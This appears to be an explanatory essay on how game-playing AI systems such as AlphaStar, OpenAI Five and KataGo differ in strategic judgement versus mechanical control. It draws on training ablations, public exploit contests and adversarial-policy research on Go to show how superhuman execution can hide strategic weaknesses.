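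Removing human limits changes the game. Vinyals and colleagues observe that the superhuman abilities of earlier StarCraft programs, such as making tens of thousands of actions a minute, "invalidate certain strategies". The rule that Immortals beat Stalkers holds when humans play. VICE's *DeepMind’s ‘StarCraft’ Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* suggests that AlphaStar could help designers test the game's balance, but a program with inhuman control could lead them to weaken Stalkers even though the unit is not too strong when humans control it.

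The balance argument also limits how well the objection defends AlphaStar. If superhuman control makes Stalkers beat everything, including the units meant to stop them, then building Stalkers every time is the correct choice. It is also an easy choice, because the player has little reason to scout or prepare a second plan. AlphaStar could have chosen well in the Stalker game without showing much of the skill that StarCraft demands from humans.

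### Comparing choices when execution is equal

The objection shows that nobody can rank strategies without specifying execution. An evaluator can still compare strategists by giving both players the same execution and seeing who chooses better.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, build this idea into their definitions. In their model, a player picks a target action, and a random error then changes it. The value of a target is the average reward after allowing for that player's errors:

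V(a, σ) = E[R(s, a + ε)]

Here a is the target, σ describes the player's accuracy, ε is the random error, R is the reward, s is the current situation, and E means the average over possible errors. Decision-making skill is the tendency to pick targets with a high V. A champion who aims at the treble 20 and a beginner who aims below the centre can both be excellent decision-makers. (Estimating the two skills from a player's throws is a separate statistical problem.)

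In *Play Like the Pros?*, Haugh and Wang (2020) show how to measure the value of better choices with execution held fixed. They used data from the 2019 season to model how accurately each of the world's top 16 darts professionals threw at different parts of the board. They then compared two ways of choosing targets, keeping the player's throwing ability the same. One minimised the expected number of turns the player needed to finish, while the other also took the opponent's score and strategy into account. The second method raised the chance of winning a single game, or leg, by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, but it raised the chance of winning a match of up to 35 legs by as much as 2.3 points. Since only the choice of target differed, the whole gain came from strategy. The gain is measured against a method that already chose its targets very well, so its small size doesn't show that strategy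 hardly matters in darts.

A fair comparison also requires each player to choose strategies suited to the execution they will have. One player commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* argued that AlphaStar often took fights with the worse army because it could out-control its opponent. The player said that if two equally skilled people took over those fights from the replays, the human professional's side would usually win. If that is true, the fights would be bad choices for a human, but AlphaStar was choosing for its own level of control. A fairer test would train AlphaStar under human limits and then evaluate the fights it picks.

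The winner of such a comparison may depend on the level of execution. In the invented table, the balanced army is the better choice in the human column, while Stalkers are better in the machine column. A good strategist would choose the army that suits their own level of execution. Strategic competence therefore includes knowing one's own limits, which the camera agent may not have known when it built mostly Stalkers and lost to Komincz's Immortals.

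Some mistakes don't depend on execution. That agent's Oracles could not have shot down Komincz's transport, however fast it played. Failing to adapt is a strategic fault whenever the player could have known about a better option and was able to carry it out. The fault may do less harm to a very fast player, but it is still a bad decision. AlphaStar kept making this kind of mistake on the ladder after DeepMind had slowed it down. In the suspected ladder games that Korzekwa examined, its speed never went above 380 APM, and its peaks came outside combat.

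Greater speed can't make a perfect strategist worse, because a player can always leave the extra actions unused. But when Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit on AlphaStar's actions in a smaller experiment, they trained weaker agents, and they suggest that these agents may have put more effort into refining their micro than into learning diverse strategies. If so, the best plan available was at least as good as before, but the agents failed to find it.

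## Why training can improve control more than strategy

Training makes small changes to what an agent already does and keeps the ones that win more games, rather than searching directly for the best plan. These changes can greatly improve the agent's control, but they can't reach many strategies, so the agent can miss a better plan.

### Learning from one result per game

AlphaStar received its win-or-loss signal only after thousands of actions. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning, known as credit assignment. *Learning to Play* points out that in StarCraft players choose their units early, but the effects appear only when the armies meet much later. If an agent chooses the right army but loses because it fights badly, the loss counts against the choice of army too.

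Over many games these errors average out, but some decisions come up far more often than others. An agent may have hundreds of chances in one game to pull back a damaged unit. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes a much rarer decision. A Zerg player who sees Mutalisks coming should build Hydralisks, which requires upgrading the main building first, and an agent might make that upgrade once in thousands of steps. It therefore gets very little evidence about the decision, however important it is.

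Improvements in control also raise an agent's win rate immediately. Suppose an agent wins half its games, so its average result is 0. If it gets slightly better at retreating damaged units and wins 52 per cent, its average result rises to +0.04, and the algorithm makes those retreats more likely. The agent can then make another small improvement. Retreating at the right moment helps with most armies and against most opponents, so the agent usually keeps the gain when its opponent changes.

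A new strategy often makes an agent play worse at first. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build ground units and control them well. If it builds aircraft instead, it will handle them clumsily and lose more often.

| Plan | Win rate with the agent's present control | Win rate after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ground units | 50% | 55% |
| Aircraft | 20% | 65% |

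Aircraft would be the better choice after practice, but training relies on the results in the middle column. The agent's average result with aircraft is −0.6, so the algorithm makes building them less probable. The agent then practises with them less, and its results with them stay poor. DeepMind describes this as a vicious cycle in which training concentrates on whichever strategies are easiest to improve. As in darts, the best strategy depends on execution, but training evaluates each strategy at the agent's current level of execution.

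The agent is also very unlikely to discover the aircraft plan by accident. Suppose the plan takes ten correct decisions in a row, and an agent acting at random gets each one right one time in ten. It would complete the plan once in 10 billion games. If it started with habits copied from humans and got each decision right 80 per cent of the time, it would complete the plan in about one game in nine.

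Changing to a different army or preparing for a long game usually takes many connected decisions, so an agent is less likely to learn to do either through small steps. Some parts of strategy can be learned gradually, such as the timing of an attack, which an agent can improve a few seconds at a time. Some feats of control also require several new habits at once.

DeepMind added a learning rule, UPGO, that reduces the credit problem. If an agent plays well and then blunders, the rule scores the earlier moves by the agent's estimate of its chances just before the blunder instead of by the eventual loss. In a test against fixed opponents, UPGO raised the average win rate from 73 to 82 per cent. The rule needs good estimates, however, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that errors build up over long tasks when an algorithm trains each estimate on the next one. AlphaStar's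 estimates were based on more future steps than the one-step method in that study, so they should have built up less error.

### Why self-play goes in circles

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, because each new version is only the policy that does best against the previous one (a "best response").

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions equally. If half the past versions played rock and half played paper, then paper averages +0.5 against them, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next version plays paper. Once paper makes up more than two-thirds of the past versions, scissors scores higher than paper. In the long run, each move's share approaches one third, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average.

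Cycling probably harms strategy more than control, because wasting fewer shots helps an agent against nearly every opponent, while an army that beats one opponent may lose to the next. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes transitive strength, where a better player beats everyone who is worse, from styles that beat one another in cycles, but it doesn't divide skill into control and strategy.

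They also tested how many opponents a learner needs. For each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, they assembled about 1,000 players of different strengths. They then simulated a population that kept replacing its oldest member with a player that beat the current population on average. In an artificial game where strength was purely transitive, a population of one was enough. In the real games, small populations cycled, while those above a critical size almost always reached the best strategies. If control is mostly transitive, plain self-play can train it well even while the agent's strategies cycle.

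### How DeepMind kept more strategies in play

Two of DeepMind's remedies used human games to stop the agent from abandoning strategies before it had learned to execute them. The first was the strategy summary z, which records the first 20 buildings and units that a human player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. During training, the main agents could earn extra rewards for matching a z chosen at random from human games. One reward compared the order in which the agent and the human built things, and others compared what they had built. Each reward was active a quarter of the time.

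If z came from a player who built aircraft, AlphaStar could get some reward for building them even in a game it lost. It therefore kept practising with aircraft, so the 20 per cent in the invented table could rise to 65.

The second remedy was the penalty for departing from human-like play. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to compare AlphaStar's choices with those of the imitation policy. The penalty grew with the difference. AlphaStar could still depart from human-like play, but doing so had to win enough games to outweigh the penalty.

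The league dealt with cycling. In the *Nature* version, DeepMind trained 12 agents at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them as opponents.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past exploiters or players it has forgotten how to beat (15%) | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents, including earlier versions if the current ones are too strong | To find flaws in the main agents |
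| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

An exploiter doesn't have to be good against every opponent, so it can specialise in one trick. Each time DeepMind saved a copy of a main exploiter, it reset the exploiter to the imitation policy. It did the same for league exploiters a quarter of the time. The resets let exploiters start again from a wide range of human strategies.

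If AlphaStar played each of almost 900 saved players equally often, a rare trick might have little effect on its training. DeepMind therefore had it play difficult opponents more often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, and a larger p gives the hardest opponents a larger share of the games. With p = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the hardest opponent gets 60 per cent of the games and the easiest about 7 per cent.

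### What the remedies were worth

DeepMind tested these parts with ablations, experiments that remove or change one component and train again. To save computing power, it used one map and only Protoss against Protoss. It included exploiters only when it was testing the league itself. Each agent trained for 10<sup>10</sup> steps, which takes a little over two days at the speed given in the *Nature* paper, compared with 44 days for the full league.

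The researchers then rated each agent over about 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. The ratings work like Elo, with 0 for a program that never acts. The game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418 and its "elite" opponent 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
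| The same, with the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was much worse than the "very easy" opponent. Starting from imitation helped greatly, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 rating points. Adding a penalty for straying from human play raised the rating by another 380. The agent improved much less when it was free to change in any direction than when it had to stay close to human play, as the aircraft example would predict. However, these ratings don't measure strategy separately, and the penalty may also have protected good habits of control.

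The league helped too. Main agents alone reached 1,540, adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

In DeepMind's comparison of training opponents, plain self-play produced a generally strong agent that kept forgetting how to beat older opponents, a weakness its rating did not reflect. It scored 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for the agent trained on the usual mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. But against the past version that gave each agent the most trouble, the self-play agent won only 46 per cent of games on average, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture-trained agent.

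### Raising and lowering the speed limit

In the ablation most relevant to the dispute about AlphaStar, DeepMind trained agents with the ladder version's action limit, lower limits, twice the ladder version's limit, and no limit.

| Limit, relative to the ladder version | Actions allowed in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | About 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
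| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | Unrestricted | 1,392 |

Severe limits on how often an agent could act reduced its performance, but halving the limit reduced it by only four points. An agent limited to about two actions in five seconds still scored far above the game's elite opponent. Good decisions, or at least good habits copied from humans, evidently matter a lot when a player can rarely act.

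More speed also made the agents weaker. Doubling the limit lowered their rating by 129 points, slightly more than cutting it to a quarter did. Under the formula DeepMind used for its league ratings, a 129-point gap means the stronger agent wins about 60 per cent of the time.

Vinyals and colleagues found this surprising. They suggested that the faster agents refined their micro instead of learning diverse strategies, which fits the account of training above. A faster agent can make more small improvements in control, and each one brings an immediate reward. It may also win with an ordinary army where a slower agent would have needed a different one.

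This explanation is tentative because the published comparison gives ratings and doesn't show whether the faster agents used fewer strategies. The ratings may also have other causes. An agent that acts more often may use more steps per game, and so play fewer games before reaching 10<sup>10</sup> steps. The faster agents also trained against equally fast opponents, while the test agents came from a league with the normal limit, so training may have prepared the faster agents poorly for the test. Finally, DeepMind published one rating for each limit. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it measures that agent well, but a second agent trained the same way might have been stronger or weaker.

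The result also can't show whether speed helped AlphaStar beat Komincz, because it comes from agents that trained under different limits and then played other programs. Giving an already trained agent more speed could still provide a large advantage against a human.

### Attempts to reproduce the training

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to train a StarCraft II agent with AlphaStar's methods but far less computing power. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. When they copied AlphaStar's league roles, the agents soon relied on five kinds of unit and gradually stopped using the others over five days. An earlier version trained for 20 days with much the same result.

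The strategy summary z also lost its influence. The main agent drifted away from the human build orders even though it could earn rewards for following them. When the researchers always applied those rewards, the agent stayed closer to the human plans but improved much more slowly. The match-up may partly explain the loss of variety, since Zerg against Zerg may not need many strategies. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar itself used only four kinds of unit in its Zerg-against-Zerg ladder games.

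The researchers brought back some variety by training exploiters that each specialised in a particular unit or strategy. The main agent then answered Mutalisks with Hydralisks, and built more units that detect hidden enemies when it faced Lurkers, which attack from underground. The researchers had written rules into the training that pushed the agent towards both answers, so this apparent strategic adaptation shows only that an agent can learn such responses with help. It might not have found them through trial and error.

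Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, argues that human guidance, through z and the penalty, encourages the agent to imitate people and discourages it from exploring new tactics. In DeepMind's ablations, removing them made the agents weaker after a short training run, so Liu's objection doesn't mean AlphaStar would have done better without them. The penalty stops an agent from forgetting aircraft, but it can also stop the agent from discovering a plan that no human has tried.

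### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models has found similar problems with long tasks. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that spreading one final reward over more decisions doesn't show which decision mattered. It cites a study in which agents settled into safe, repetitive behaviour, but cautions against generalising from that one failure.

Agents learn faster when training allows fewer steps per task, but the gains may not last. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to use websites with a limit of 5 or 20 steps per task. The 5-step agents learned quickly, then got worse with further training. The 20-step agents learned slowly but eventually became more robust, especially on complex sites that needed exploration. The limit made little difference on simpler sites.

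One solution is to start with short tasks and lengthen them. *h1* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that this can greatly reduce the number of examples an agent needs. An agent that trains on the full task from the start fails almost every attempt, so it learns almost nothing from the reward.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that execution improves first but strategy can follow. The study tracked eight models as they trained on reasoning problems, and separated phrases that guide a solution, such as proposals to try another approach, from calculations and other routine steps. The models often became confident in the routine steps first, and only later used a wider range of guiding phrases as their accuracy rose. In stronger models the first phase was short or absent. This evidence is indirect, because a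 more varied choice of phrases isn't necessarily better planning.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to rewrite strings of letters using fixed rules, a task in which they could check every step directly. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. Some problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. The model first got better at applying single rules. Much later it began combining several rules into one valid step, and these combined steps eventually became more common than single-rule steps.

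This let it solve problems that the original model could not. The original model had solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced new procedures as well as better execution of old ones. But the model had already learned all the basic rules, and the space limit strongly favored combining them. AlphaStar could often win without discovering comparable procedures.

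Other programs have found new strategies in games where control hardly matters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of Libratus, which beat champion poker players in 2017 with unusually large bets that top players didn't use at the time. Mechanical precision gives a poker program no advantage, so it can improve only by making better decisions.

Generals.io is a closer comparison with StarCraft, because players expand across a map, hide their armies in fog and try to capture the opponent's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, using plain self-play with no human games and no league, and rewarding only wins and losses. The agent ranked first on the public ladder in all ten weeks of its run and beat the two top-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. Its practice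 games averaged about 730 turns, so a distant reward doesn't by itself prevent an agent from learning excellent strategy.

The agent needed help at first. An untrained agent playing at random almost never captures a distant base, so the researchers started with the two bases two to six squares apart and gradually moved them further away. An earlier agent for the same game became overly aggressive when trained without extra rewards for progress during the game. Straka and colleagues found that such rewards still helped early in training, but the advantage fell from 150 rating points after one day to 90 after two.

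Generals.io is also much simpler than StarCraft. A player makes at most one move every half-second and has fewer than 5,000 options for each move, compared with about 10<sup>26</sup> for AlphaStar. Every army consists of the same kind of unit, so an agent that changes its plan doesn't have to learn to control a new kind, as AlphaStar would when it first built aircraft.

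## Opponents who look for weaknesses

An agent that trains on wins and losses learns to handle the situations it meets often, but an opponent can influence which situations come up. Suppose a program has a fault that arises by chance in one game in 1,000 and always makes it lose. Over many ordinary games, the fault lowers its win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, but an opponent who knows how to trigger the fault can win every time.

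### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. The usual definition applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π, σ) be the average result of policy π against policy σ, and let v be the average result that a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. Then:

exploitability(π) = v − min<sub>σ</sub> u(π, σ)

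The last term is π's result against its best response, the opponent policy that lowers that result the most. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the amount a best response earns above the value of the game.

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, picking each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent, so v = 0. A player that always picks rock draws every game against a copy of itself but loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible. A player that picks rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points a game to the same opponent, so its exploitability is 0.25.

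Always picking rock also averages 0 against opponents who choose at random, the same as perfect play. Neither playing the strategy against itself nor averaging its results against those opponents would reveal the problem.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for larger games. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, far too many for anyone to check every opposing policy. Researchers instead look for or train an opponent that does well against the program, and the true exploitability is at least as high as that opponent's results show. If they fail to find such an opponent, a better search might still succeed.

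In StarCraft, however, the most damaging opponent may simply act faster than the agent. A bot with unlimited actions could beat an agent that planned perfectly but acted at human speed. A loss is therefore evidence of a strategic fault only if the opponent didn't win through better control.

### Repeated play against AlphaStar

Komincz's live win in January 2019 meets that condition. He used a Warp Prism, a transport that can fly a few soldiers into a base, drop them and pick them up again. When it threatened the agent's base, the agent brought its army home to defend. Komincz withdrew, the army set out again, and he came back. The agent could have left a few suitable units as guards. Instead, its army kept going back and forth, so its superb control of Stalkers helped little, while Komincz built the Immortals that won him the game.

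Komincz had found a situation he could produce at will, and the agent responded equally badly each time. Korzekwa points out that professionals don't win tournament matches by making each other repeat the same obvious mistake. He also thought the suspected ladder games suggested that later agents weren't learning to defend against such exploits.

Players on the ladder had little opportunity to look for such faults. The matchmaking system chose AlphaStar's opponents, so a player who found a weakness might never meet the program again. DeepMind ended the test of the middle version early, while its rating was still rising, because the account's anonymity had broken down after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

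The conditions made sense for estimating a rating, which would have been hard to interpret if opponents had been learning AlphaStar's habits as they went. But they also mean that the figure of 99.8 per cent comes from games against people who mostly didn't know they were playing AlphaStar or how to beat it.

The same paper warns that pursuing a high average win rate in StarCraft can produce policies that are easy to exploit. The researchers also counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles in their league, defining a cycle as one where each player beats the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About 200 cycles involved only main agents, while around 3 million involved at least one exploiter. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. This suggests that the stronger agent nearly always won among the main agents, which are generalists, but that the ranking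 no longer predicted results reliably once the specialist exploiters were included.

The closest thing to a test of repeated play against people is the streamer's reported 7–3 win at BlizzCon. The report comes from one spectator, who also guessed that the streamer would win more than 90 per cent of another 100 games. This is weak evidence, since nobody played those 100 games and an equally strong player would still win seven or more games out of ten about 17 per cent of the time.

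### The OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 program repeatedly, and its experience with an earlier bot had given it reason to expect trouble. It had built that bot in 2017 for the one-on-one version of the game. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, six games to nil, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set the bot up at a live event, where players tried to beat it by any means in more than 1,000 games.

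Players found three kinds of exploit. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into a chase around the map until the bot's defensive tower fell. Another was to buy two items that made the player faster than the bot at the start, then use that speed to get an early kill. The third was to land several difficult attacks in quick succession at the start of the game. Only the third depended mainly on mechanical precision, while the other two worked because the bot hadn't learned what to do.

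OpenAI Five, the later program for the full five-against-five game, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil on 13 April 2019. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. After the match, the OG player N0tail told an interviewer that his team would start winning "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games against the program. Irpan (2019) quoted this and predicted that once anyone could play against the program, somebody would find a simple trick that it couldn't handle.

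From 18 to 21 April OpenAI ran a public contest called Arena, which it said was meant to find out how far OpenAI Five was exploitable or could "otherwise be reliably beaten" (OpenAI, 2019). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games.

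OpenAI Five's 99.4 per cent win rate counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins. People often quit when they were losing, and some quit before the main game had begun. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it took people 459 games to get their first win.

But one team won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do that about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team was very probably the favourite by the end. Its games made up less than 0.2 per cent of the total, so they barely affected the average.

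In Dota 2, a side wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. Creeps from both sides march towards the enemy base along three lanes. According to ONE Esports, the team attacked buildings along the lanes and avoided group fights. It also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five couldn't break in. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that helped them destroy buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to protect its Ancient once the players had exposed it.

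This plan avoided the situations in which OpenAI Five was strongest. The program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 250 for a typical human response to a visual cue, and that advantage matters most in a fight. Berner and colleagues note that its style relied heavily on large group battles. Early in training, it fell far behind whenever the enemy avoided them. It later improved a great deal, but the team's success suggests that some of the weakness remained.

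Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, took a more favourable view of Arena. He told GamesBeat that a community of players had catalogued every weakness without finding "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The results support his claim that the exploits were not easy to execute. Only three other teams won even three games in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and the players who won at all were highly rated. Irpan's prediction came true, but only for a team good enough to carry out the trick. Brockman said that the program could still learn to handle invisibility, but that no amount of training would fix weaknesses in its hand-written parts.

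Losing to an opponent doesn't always reveal a particular fault. Berner and colleagues later trained a second version of the program from scratch, and it beat the original more than 98 per cent of the time, but the new version may just have been better at everything. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle as a sign of exploitation. If the attacker beats the program but loses to an ordinary player whom the program beats, the attacker can't be winning through general strength.

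### Go, where speed of hand plays no part

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A stone goes exactly where the player puts it, so better aim or control can't help a program. Any serious weakness in a Go program that beats every human must therefore be in its choice of moves.

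Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo combines a neural network with search. Its search is measured in visits, each roughly one position considered before a move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played frozen copies of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the numbers inside that network. It started with no skill, so the researchers first had it play early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and then versions that searched more.

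The first adversary won through what looks like a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

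A new adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a much deeper problem. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounded and captured the group. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
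|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games to the adversary at 10 million visits per move, a search that takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't improve its results.

The adversary was also so bad at Go that amateurs could beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the kind of cycle Wang and colleagues were looking for. KataGo's strength didn't protect it from an opponent trained only to beat it. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that in real games such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, which may still hold among players who are all trying to play well.

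People can use the ring attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone.

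Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These figures are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would be expected to lose every game at that level. The adversary was also predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Humans, who can adjust the attack during a game, have used it to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

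The adversary could practise endlessly against a frozen opponent and consult that opponent's network. An ordinary player has neither advantage, and so is unlikely to discover the attack alone. But Pelrine's games show that a player can use the attack without those advantages once someone has found it.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Soon the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

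*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own method of practising from prepared positions, which its developers had by then used for much longer. Another alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary.

The remaining defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimated that it reached the level of the top humans with 32,768 visits.

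They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
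| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a marker for moves that this rule forbids.

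The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of its games to adversaries it had already met. The long-ring attack won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, training that attack took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took few resources, but that no defence held against an adversary that could keep adapting.

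Human players see the different rings as variations on one idea and find them about equally easy to answer, but the defended programs had to learn them almost one at a time. This resembles AlphaStar's trouble with plans it hadn't met in training, even though Go has no hidden information and KataGo can search ahead. Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. They suggest that training against a varied population, as AlphaStar did, might help, though AlphaStar's own record suggests the population would have to be very varied.

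### When better control hides a gap

KataGo has no mechanical advantage and beats every human who plays it normally, yet its judgement of a position can fail completely. A strategic gap can therefore exist, and persist even in a program that strong, without superhuman control. Such control can make the gap harder for an opponent to reach and less damaging once reached.

Suppose two programs have the same strategic fault, but one has human-level control and the other has superhuman control. The numbers here are invented.

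| | Human-level control | Superhuman control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opponent brings about the bad situation | 80% | 10% |
| Opponent's chance of winning if it arises | 90% | 50% |
| Opponent's chance of winning if it doesn't | 50% | 5% |
| Opponent's chance of winning overall | 82% | 9.5% |

The second program looks far more robust, but it has the same fault. Most opponents lose a battle before they can test its judgement, and even those who do test it may still lose. In AlphaStar's fourth December game against Komincz, its control similarly made up for several bad mistakes.

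Control best hides a program's faults when opponents have to survive a fight to expose them. It does little to hide them from opponents who can avoid fighting, as Komincz did with his Warp Prism and the ten-win team did in Arena. Control also hides faults that appear only late in a game, since a program that usually wins early rarely plays that long.

Strengths other than mechanical precision can also hide a strategic weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo for years after its 2019 release, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. KataGo's ordinary strength had concealed them. Four days of Arena, or a few dozen anonymous ladder games, gave opponents much less opportunity to find weaknesses. A good Go player who learns the ring attack can use it straight away, while a StarCraft player who knows exactly what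 a program does wrong may still be too slow to exploit it.

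## How evaluators separate the two abilities

Superhuman control can hide a program's bad decisions, so evaluators have to account for it before they can judge the decisions. One method is to train an opponent to look for faults, as researchers did with KataGo, but this works best in games where control hardly matters. Evaluators have tried five other methods for faster games.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Blind spot |
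|---|---|---|
| Interface limit | What a program can see, or how fast and how often it can act | Any ability the limit leaves out, usually accuracy |
| Handicap test | The finished program and its opponents, while one ability gets worse | Plans the program would have learned if it had trained with the weaker ability |
| Statistical estimation | A model of how aim and choice together produce a player's actions | Games in which nobody can calculate what each action is worth |
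| Expert review | The recorded game | The expert's assumptions about what the player can carry out |
| Matches between programs with the same controls | The interface | Differences in how well each program has learned to use it |

### Interface limits

On the ladder, AlphaStar saw the map through a camera, acted after a delay and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Most of the professionals in Korzekwa's replay analysis peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM) during combat, though AlphaStar's actions don't convert exactly into the APM that the game displays. The limit looks about right for a human over five seconds, but a fight can be decided in much less time.

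As with the January limits, AlphaStar could act little while two armies approached each other and then take all 22 of its allowed actions in the first second of the fight, a rate of 1,320 a minute. Any cap on an average rate allows such bursts, and a longer window allows larger ones. A cap of 264 actions over a whole minute would allow all 264 in one second.

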